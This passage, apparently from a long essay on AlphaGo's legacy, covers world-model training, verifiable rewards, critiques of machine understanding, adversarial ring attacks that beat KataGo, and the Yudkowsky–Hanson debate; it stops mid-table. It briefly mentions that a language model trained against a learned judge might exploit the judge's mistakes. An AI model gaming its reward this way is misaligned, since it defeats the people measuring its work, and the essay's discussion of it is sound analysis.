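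### Practising inside a learned model

Newer systems use a learned model for practice as well as planning. Researchers call this kind of model a *world model*, and many generate video of what an agent would see after each action.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system trained to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without playing the game during training. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict whether an action would complete a task. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside its own predictions.

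Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long tests in the real game. That is weak compared with people who know the game, who need about 20 minutes on average. But finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had learned to do it from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of tests, compared with 11% for an agent that used Google's Gemma 3 model to imitate the same players.

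Recorded human play replaced the live game as the source of experience, and most of the recordings may not need labels for the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with all of them. They hope future models will learn mostly from ordinary web videos. But this model was far from exact. It kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

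Such errors are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever appears to succeed. If a world model wrongly shows a cup rising when the robot's gripper has missed it, training will teach the robot to miss. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives errors less time to build up by having the robot practise in short imagined stretches that start from recorded real situations. An earlier version of the method also occasionally collected new data from the real robot and used it to correct the model.

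This training raised average success on six real-robot tasks by 16.7 percentage points, and raised success at packaging a phone, which has four stages, from 30% to 75%. But Zhou and colleagues needed human demonstrations and real robot data before the imagined practice could begin. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

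Other researchers mix imagined and real practice. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot trained this way succeeded in 82% of attempts on average, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, an established method that learns from real practice and human corrections. A world model trained only on general video did poorly on the robot's own tasks until the researchers adapted it. So learned models reduce the real experience a robot needs, but do not replace it.

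Finn's remark about conventional simulators also now holds only in part. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a robot that learned from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. It succeeded in 35% of real-world trials, with only ten trials per task. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) started with a general model that completed 1.6% of a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised this to 74.4%, and the skills carried over to a different robot and to the real world. Partway through training, the model's success on a group of longer tasks it had not yet trained on had also risen from 0.4% to 39%, whereas AlphaZero had shown no such transfer between games.

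A learned simulator can predict text instead of video. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that do this, describes WebSynthesis, in which a language model predicts how a website will respond to each click. A tree search like AlphaGo's explores these simulated websites, and a second model learns from the results. On a test of web tasks, the second model matched one trained on a similar amount of data from real websites.

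A video model's usefulness for training depends more on accuracy than on appearance. A realistic video of a robot tightening a bottle cap is useful only if the same movements would tighten a real one. Hafner and colleagues noted in 2025 that general video models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could produce varied scenes but struggled with the precise physics of objects, which limited their use for training. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with "advanced physics".

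### Where a program can check the answer

The critics have better evidence in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning advanced fastest in these fields in 2025 and 2026, because a *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can check the answers. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a language model, R1-Zero, that it had trained by rewarding correct answers and a required format. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the answers because the model might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a danger that also exists with world models.

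DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest of these systems to AlphaZero. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning procedure and wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score would have earned a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into Lean and some solutions took days.

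A proof in Lean has all six properties that made Go suitable. The rules are exact, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part, the program can freely return to an earlier step, checking is fast, and the final result is definite. AlphaProof's success therefore extended AlphaZero's method to a far more important subject without removing its main requirement.

By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and that a version in the proof checker Lean followed the next day. The result shows how far AI has come in a field where answers can be checked, but since Lean confirmed a proof that already existed, it doesn't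 show that the models needed a proof checker to find it.

A verifier also has to do less than a perfect simulator does. Software tests can score a program without predicting what its users will do, and many more tasks have checkable answers than have exact rules. But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, so a faulty program can pass them.

Grading only the final answer also provides less information than AlphaGo's search did. Patel points out in his introduction to *Eric Jang* that a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, before its answer is graded. Simple forms of reinforcement learning must then determine which tokens mattered. AlphaGo Zero's search could recommend a better move at every turn because it had the rules.

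### Language models became broad without a simulator

Language models showed that general ability does not require practice in a perfect simulator. If it did, the critics' objection would have been a strong reason to think general ability was far off. Language models first acquired their breadth by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The text supplies the right answer at each step, so this training needs no simulator, opponent or verifier. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for each task.

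Companies then used people's ratings to make such models more helpful. They typically trained a second network to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Unlike the result of a game of Go, this reward was learned and imperfect, but it worked well enough to produce ChatGPT.

Self-play contributed almost nothing to that early breadth, so this history does not vindicate AlphaGo's method. It fits better with LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning from rewards was only the cherry. The critics were right that AlphaZero's method could not transfer directly from board games to the real world, where it lacked a simulator. But that did not prevent researchers from building broader systems, because other methods did not need one.

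Training on text now gives language models much of the background knowledge that Kambhampati had said people rely on. Reinforcement learning can then build on attempts that already succeed occasionally, as it did with the robot model that began with a 1.6% success rate. AlphaStar and AlphaProof also learned from human examples before they improved by trial and error, as the original AlphaGo did, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

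## "It does not understand the game": performance, competence and hidden weaknesses

Exact simulation gave AlphaGo plenty of practice, but critics denied that the program understood the game. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, had made this argument a year before the Lee Sedol match, when chess was still the best example. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), he granted that dozens of laptop programs played better chess than any human ever had, but thought they had "nowhere near human level competence at chess". He argued that a competent person can say which kinds of move are good and teach them to someone else, while a chess program could help a learner only as a sparring partner and did not know that it was playing a game.

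### Brooks's argument

Brooks's reasoning has four steps:

1. When we see a person do one thing well, we estimate what else that person can do.
2. These estimates are usually good, because related abilities tend to come together in people.
3. A machine can do the one thing without having the related abilities.
4. So the same kind of estimate is unreliable when we apply it to a machine.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks illustrated the first two steps with everyday cases. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we think it worth asking them how to pay for the bus. If a shop assistant sends us to the garden tools when we want an electrical fitting, we ask someone else where the bathroom fixtures are. These guesses work because of how people learn. Someone who can give directions has usually spent time in the city and probably taken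 a bus there.

For the third step, Brooks used a photograph of young people playing Frisbee, which a Google program had captioned correctly in 2014. He pointed out in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018) that a person who could write the caption would also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The program had learned only to turn coloured pixels into strings of words. Brooks put AlphaGo in the same class, saying it "had no idea what a game actually was".

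The third step is about particular machines, so it can go out of date. Current language models can answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions. Brooks later extended the argument to these models in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that they "cannot reason at all". That claim is no longer tenable in any ordinary sense of "reason", because OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture. But the third step was true of AlphaGo, which could represent only Go positions.

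Brooks's four steps support only the modest conclusion that we should not credit a machine with everything a person of equal skill would know. He mostly defended that conclusion, but he came close to a much stronger one, that we can learn nothing from a machine's performance about what else it can do, when he wrote that better brute-force chess "gets us no closer to competence in chess". The four steps rule out guesses based on how abilities go together in people, but not guesses based on how engineers built the machine. In October 2017, someone who had read how AlphaGo Zero learned Go had good reason to expect the method to work for chess, and two months later DeepMind showed that it did.

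### Does AlphaGo play Go at all?

Brooks accepted that computers play chess better than people. In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, the philosopher Lyre (2019) questioned whether such programs play at all, and reached a different answer under each of two theories of meaning.

Nobody could learn from grammar alone that the word "tree" refers to trees, but a knight in chess does not refer to anything. The rules fix its role, and a player who understands that role understands everything the piece means in the game. The same is true of stones in Go. On this theory, AlphaGo could learn all the meaning it needed from training, even though it had no contact with the world outside the board.

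The other theory comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that rules exist only within a shared public practice. He imagined a god who creates, in a wilderness, an exact copy of part of England that lasts only two minutes. One of the inhabitants does just what an English mathematician does when calculating. Wittgenstein suggested that this person is not calculating, because the activity belongs to no practice of mathematics. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it takes no part in the human practice of the game. Lyre called Wittgenstein's view radical and controversial, and did not base his own account on it.

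By Wittgenstein's standard, AlphaGo is not playing Go, but this does not affect how good its moves will be. A copy of Lee Sedol that existed for only two minutes would not be playing Go either, but it would make the same moves as Lee. The theory of roles is more useful here because researchers can test it. If training taught a program the role of every arrangement of stones, it should not badly misjudge arrangements that beginners can follow.

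### Move 78

AlphaGo badly misjudged one position in Seoul. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee won the fourth game on 13 March 2016 after losing the first three. His 78th move wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and its estimate did not collapse until around move 87. Hassabis added that by what AlphaGo "thought" he just meant the output of the value network.

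AlphaGo's policy network had given Lee's move an extremely low probability, so the search had probably explored it very little. But this game is weak evidence that AlphaGo lacked understanding, because strong human players also overlook surprising moves, and few of them would have found this one. Better evidence would be a kind of position that people find easy and a program reliably gets wrong. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test it for such positions, but they could test KataGo, which learns much as AlphaZero did and had become stronger than any human player.

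### How researchers learned to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary learned from games against it. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive its output, but had no access to the weights. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

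In the first result, the adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count even stones that could not avoid capture. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but this is little evidence about understanding, because people would have scored the same positions as wins for KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

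They then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. In these games, KataGo's stones form a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A person can see the danger and avoid it. KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

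The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games, although a search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

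The adversary loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, even though its search kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Wang and colleagues also describe separate research by Timbers and others, whose attack beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

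People can carry out the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*, and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. Pelrine had no computer help during play. On a public Go server, Pelrine also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

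### Why KataGo misjudged rings

A group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one *liberty*, an empty point next to it. A network could judge a group's safety by passing a rough count of liberties from each stone to its neighbours. If the group forms a ring, the count might travel all the way round, counting the same liberties more than once and making a dying group look safe. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer thought it more than 70% likely that something like this was happening. The shortcut would give the right answer in over 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it with a correct but more complicated method.

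If this is right, KataGo had learned a rule that agreed with the rules of Go in almost all positions, and the difference showed only in positions that self-play rarely produced. This counts against the suggestion that training supplies everything a piece means in the game. The program misjudged the fate of a ring of stones, which can be worked out from the rules without any knowledge of the outside world.

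One objection is that the contest was unfair. Nobody can copy a human champion, freeze the copy and play millions of games against it to find a weakness. If somebody could, people might have exploitable habits too. A human who lost to the same trick twice would also start to look out for it. The objection is a good reason not to treat the 97% figure as a general measure of KataGo's understanding. But it does not justify dismissing the weakness, because the trick is easy to describe and a novice can learn to defend against it in minutes.

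In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus concluded from Pelrine's games that we can never be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. The games give good reason not to assume that the systems will, but they do not show that deep learning can never do so. KataGo handles most of the new positions it meets in ordinary games extremely well.

### How far defences helped

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions and tried two further defences. They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. Separately, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network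 with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points.

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, version of December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, version of December 2023 | altered ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
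| Training from ring positions, version of May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | altered ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 simulations per move, so the versions in the table searched far more than they needed to beat people.

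Most of the new attacks still used rings. They differed in the size of the ring or in the stones inside it, and people found these differences trivial. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input lists the moves this rule forbids, so missing information does not explain the mistake.

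The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary's success rate against the program from the nine rounds fell from 81% to 4% when that program ran 4,096 simulations per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary for general readers, noted that the new attacks took more computing to find than an attack on an undefended KataGo. But the two defences that trained KataGo on attacks worked much better against those attacks than against new ones. A person who understood why one ring was in danger would recognise a larger ring as the same problem, so KataGo's weakness against new attacks is close to what one would expect from Brooks's argument.

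The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has few chances to explore strategies that neither side would choose. They and Wang's team suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for *StarCraft II*.

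### Perfect endgames and a match in 2026

The attacks test KataGo against opponents that look for its weaknesses, but it can also be compared with perfect play. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgame puzzles that split into small independent regions, so that a conventional program could work out the best moves exactly. White moves first in each puzzle and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single small mistake loses the game.

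With 100 simulations per move, a strong KataGo network found a winning move in about 16 of the 22 original puzzles. More search helped at first, but accuracy then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer one. KataGo also played against the exact solver from positions that arise when nine of the puzzles are played out correctly. It kept the win in 90.8% of these positions, most of which were easier.

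These mistakes differ from the ring blunders. The puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go, and the hardest require the player to rank several moves of nearly equal value. Few people could solve them reliably. KataGo's errors here show that it is imperfect, like every human player, but not that it lacks something people have.

A match in July 2026 better shows how KataGo compares with people in normal play. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued the handicap at about 17 points and reported that Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, and the players mostly competed for territory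 with little fighting, according to now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

The best player in the world needed a head start of two stones to win a normal match, even with far more time to think, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had given KataGo nine stones and won. The versions of KataGo were different, and the later one had trained on ring positions, but no single rating could predict both results. A rating summarises how a program does against opponents who play good Go, and is a poor guide to how it does against opponents whose moves are bad by normal standards but exploit a flaw in the program.

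### Intelligence as efficient learning

Brooks described what AlphaGo lacked mainly through examples. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, offered an exact definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. In simplified form, the credit a system earns for mastering a task is proportional to

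generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system had at the start, including anything its designers built in. *Experience* is the information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the final test requires a lot that the training did not supply.

On this definition, skill alone proves little about intelligence, because designers can produce it by supplying enough priors or experience. Deep Blue's designers supplied priors, in the form of thousands of hand-made scoring factors, while AlphaGo's supplied experience, in the form of millions of games. Both make the denominator large. The numerator is small in both cases because the programs played the same game in the match that they had been prepared for. The finished AlphaGo learned nothing while it played Lee, so the formula makes sense only as a measure of DeepMind's training method.

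Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

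For years AI systems did badly at ARC. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it, or 87.5% with far more computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, when leading models scored a few per cent. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%. That model is now several generations old, so its score is best read as a lower limit on what AI can do in late 2026. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small unfamiliar games without instructions. It measures efficiency much more directly than the earlier versions because it takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people.

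The language models' progress weakens the claim that machine skill is always narrow and acquired one task at a time. But high ARC scores are open to Chollet's objection, because developers can train on similar puzzles and spend heavily on computing for each answer. Commenting on o3's result, Chollet said that passing the test did not mean achieving general intelligence.

### Winning without understanding

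Even if Brooks was right about AlphaGo and it scores poorly on Chollet's definition, it still beat Lee four games to one. Understanding, in these critics' sense, concerns what else a system can do and how it copes with the unfamiliar. A system can lack such understanding and still win nearly every game it plays against people, so the lack does not limit how well it can perform the task itself.

Brooks had a partial answer to this. In his essay on the three laws, he noted that chess is a closed world where no unexpected pieces can appear, whereas a driver may meet a tornado, a blizzard or a sheet of blowing polystyrene. People handle such events with abilities unrelated to driving. A system without those abilities needs training for each event, and there may be a million of them. This is a good argument that a lack of wider competence limits performance more in open settings than in Go. How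 much more depends on how often surprises occur, how much harm they do and how many of them the training covers, so it has to be judged case by case.

Even a severe weakness may be of little use to an opponent who doesn't know about it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and it kept beating people even though the ring weakness was already in its network. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

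## Is a narrow success evidence about general intelligence?

AlphaGo was not generally intelligent, and DeepMind never said it was, but its success could still be evidence about general intelligence. That depends on how likely the success was under different views of AI. In the same way, a positive blood test is evidence of a disease if sick people test positive more often than healthy people do. A few critics were therefore mistaken to infer that AlphaGo's success showed nothing about general intelligence just because AlphaGo itself was not general.

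### What "no evidence" would require

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation if it is false)

*P* stands for probability. The ratio shows how far the observation should change someone's belief:

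new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 makes the hypothesis more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. So the claim that AlphaGo "showed nothing" about general intelligence means that its success was exactly as likely under one view of general intelligence as under the opposite view. In conversation, people who say "no evidence" often mean "hardly any", which is easier to defend.

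A narrow success could be no evidence at all about general intelligence. Carlini, a computer scientist, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he used to think of AI research as building towers. Each tower can be taller than the last, but no tower will reach the moon, and a new record should not change anyone's mind about that. His objection to the comparison is that physical laws explain why a tower cannot reach the moon. Nobody had found a law that stops neural networks short of general intelligence, so a critic in 2016 had to argue that such a limit existed.

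The ratio also depends on how fully we describe the observation. "A computer beat a champion" is true of both Deep Blue and AlphaGo. But people wrote Deep Blue's scoring function by hand, which they could do whether or not general learning methods would ever prove useful. AlphaGo learned to score positions that nobody knew how to score. That was more likely if learning methods were widely useful, so AlphaGo's win could be evidence for them even if Deep Blue's was not.

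### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each give a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that a few general learning methods will be enough to build broad AI. They then learn that a program trained by self-play has become superhuman at Go.

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the hypothesis is true | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of success if it is false | 30% | 45% |
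| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1.11 |
| Belief after a success | 33% | 22% |
| Belief if the program had failed | 12.5% | 18.5% |

The enthusiast doubles the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. The sceptic multiplies the same odds by only 1.11, which raises the probability to about 22%. Both reason correctly, but they disagree about how likely self-play was to succeed at Go, especially if general methods are not enough.

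The last row gives a way to test a claim of "no evidence". If failure would have lowered someone's belief, success has to raise it, because the two possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the old one. The enthusiast expected success with a probability of 36%, so the average is 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%. A critic who would have treated a failure at Go as a sign of deep learning's limits therefore cannot also claim that success was no evidence.

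Even the enthusiast still thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Raising a belief from 20% to 90% takes evidence that is 36 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false, and nobody argued that the evidence from AlphaGo was that strong. Langford and LeCun could therefore reject the claim that general AI needed no more breakthroughs without denying that AlphaGo was some evidence.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would overstate the evidence, because the three successes were not independent. If they had been, a ratio of 2 for each would have raised the enthusiast's probability from 20% to 67%. But once AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, further success with similar methods became more likely whether or not the hypothesis was true, so it added less evidence.

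Nobody in 2016 or 2017 published such numbers. Brooks had given good reason not to base them on what a person with AlphaGo's skill could do. The better arguments of the time relied on how the programs worked and what similar methods had already achieved.

### Nielsen and Bostrom: the method mattered more than the win

Nielsen thought many articles about the Lee Sedol match gave the wrong reasons for its importance. They stressed that Go is harder than chess, or that the win came ten years earlier than expected. Neither fact shows whether AlphaGo's technique is useful for anything else, and the technique behind Deep Blue had turned out to be useful for little besides chess.

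Nielsen saw AlphaGo as one case in a pattern. DeepMind's earlier system had learned to play 49 Atari games, in many cases better than human experts. In 2015, Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge had described a way for a network to learn an artist's style and apply it to another picture, for example by redoing a photograph of the Eiffel Tower in the style of van Gogh. In each case a network had learned something that people do by intuition and that programmers had struggled to write down. Nielsen considered AlphaGo "the leading edge of an extremely important development" rather than a revolutionary breakthrough in itself.

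He also wrote that the word "intuition" covers many mental activities, and that networks that are good at some may be no good at others. He therefore warned against concluding that general AI was just around the corner because computers could already do logic and AlphaGo seemed to show that they could do intuition. He pointed out that in 2014 researchers had fooled an excellent image-recognition network by changing pictures too slightly for people to notice. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones later showed a similar fragility in Go.

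Both halves of this judgement have held up well. Nielsen asked whether computers might soon capture some of the intuition that goes into writing proofs or stories, and language models now write both. But that took years and a different kind of training, so he was right not to infer from AlphaGo that general AI was imminent.

*Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016), a report for the news agency AFP, quoted Nick Bostrom making a similar point. He said that AlphaGo was more interesting than Deep Blue or Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, because "the algorithms it uses are potentially more general-purpose". The report appeared the day before the match began, so his remark was about AlphaGo's design and did not depend on the result. AlphaZero soon confirmed his point for chess and shogi, though by saying "potentially" he had left open how much more widely the algorithms would apply.

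The same report quoted Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, who thought machines might never reproduce things like common sense or humour. His forecast has turned out much less accurate than Bostrom's.

### Yudkowsky: progress could be simple, fast and concentrated

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used the program as evidence about how AI would advance. He and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about a scenario called *foom*. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 blog post, describes the typical version, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. Hanson instead expected AI developers to advance more or less together, each relying on knowledge and components from many others.

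Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero fitted his view better than Hanson's. It played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, whereas Hanson had emphasised accumulated knowledge. One laboratory had built it from a few standard parts, whereas Hanson expected a system for any field to need many specialised parts from other companies. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

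Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" but still considered it evidence about general intelligence. Hanson's view implied that progress would be slow and spread across many companies even after researchers discovered what makes people so general. If so, Yudkowsky argued, progress without that discovery should not have looked so fast and simple.

This argument has a gap, since slow progress on general AI does not imply slow progress at Go, where progress may be fast precisely because the task is narrow. Yudkowsky considered part of this objection, noting that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from self-play. He replied that people had the same advantage and still took centuries to learn the game. Anyone who thought other fields would hold AI back now had to assume that people had gathered vital facts about the world over centuries and that an AI could not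 absorb them quickly. He wanted this assumption written down so that people would notice if it proved false.

A commenter on the post compared AlphaGo Zero with humanity as a whole, assuming that 120 million people have played Go seriously, at about 44,000 games each. That makes roughly 5.3 trillion games, about a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played. Lake and colleagues had compared AlphaGo with Lee Sedol alone and found that AlphaGo played more games, because Lee could learn from what earlier players had worked out. Another commenter, who knew Go, doubted that the number of games matters much, since strong players also learn by solving problems and discussing positions. The calculation is too rough to settle the question, but it shows how AlphaGo Zero could look wasteful next to one player and very efficient next to humanity.

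Yudkowsky conceded that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that betting against its speed was a losing bet. This does not cancel his argument, because if an event had a 10% chance on his view and a 5% chance on Hanson's, it still favors his view by a ratio of 2 to 1. But the concession shows that he could not tell from his theory what to expect, which is a reason to be wary of large ratios worked out after the event.

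### Hanson: one more tool

Hanson replied that finding one more simple general tool could not be much evidence either way, because computer science already had many. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. None of these tools had brought human-level AI close. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one researchers would need.

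He expected that software able to do many things would have to be complex. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend much of their effort managing the details. He had compared a general AI to a nation rather than a firm when he wrote about AlphaGo in 2016. A Go program is like a firm's product, which one secret invention can transform, but a nation's economy does so many things that no single invention changes it much.

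In effect, Hanson claimed that the likelihood ratio was close to 1. If simple tools with superhuman results appear from time to time anyway, AlphaGo Zero was nearly as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's. When a reader objected that he was treating the result as essentially no evidence, Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. His argument is much better than "it can play only Go" because it gives a reason to expect the program's success even if general AI is far away.

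Whether the argument works depends on how similar AlphaGo Zero was to earlier tools. Linear regression also has many uses, but someone has to choose what to measure and what to predict. AlphaGo Zero found its own way to judge positions in Go, where experts had failed to supply one. That seems to justify a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, but not a large one, because the method needs exact rules.

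Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, Zvi looked at the method and predicted that it should work for chess with almost no changes. Another commenter, gjm, wrote that they would be surprised if Stockfish didn't outsearch such a program on equal hardware. AlphaZero beat Stockfish within two months, although gjm fairly objected that it had used much more powerful hardware.

### Centuries to human-level AI

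In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. The estimate dates from 2012, when he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that researchers in the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. At those rates, covering the rest would take another 180 to 380 years.

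Hanson then asked other experts about their own fields, and about 15 answered, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Many put progress towards human-level AI (HLAI) at 5% or 10%, but Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1% and Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had surpassed people 20 years earlier. By 2016, a few respondents had noticed acceleration, including Henry Kautz, who reported it for language over the previous five years.

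Hanson's survey had weaknesses. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in 2016 that the respondents were just people he happened to ask. AI Impacts pointed out that extrapolating from the answers assumes human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level, although a few important subfields might get there much sooner. But Hanson sensibly asked about fields as researchers had defined them 20 years earlier, which stopped people from picking out recent successes.

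A deeper problem is that the calculation extrapolates from past progress in separate subfields, although one general method can speed up many of them at once. Language models did this for translation, question answering, summarising and tutoring. The hypothesis that a few learning methods would be enough predicted this kind of jump. Anyone who thought AlphaGo made that hypothesis even slightly more likely should have trusted the estimate slightly less.

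The estimate of "centuries" assumed that progress would continue "at past rates", which it did not. As a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, though, it now looks badly wrong. Even recent forecasters have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

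### How the two sides' predictions fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviewed the debate's records from 2008 to 2013 and judged the predictions that events had already tested. The reviewer used an informal likelihood ratio, asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened, and concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better" overall.

| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Main reason |
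|---|---|---|
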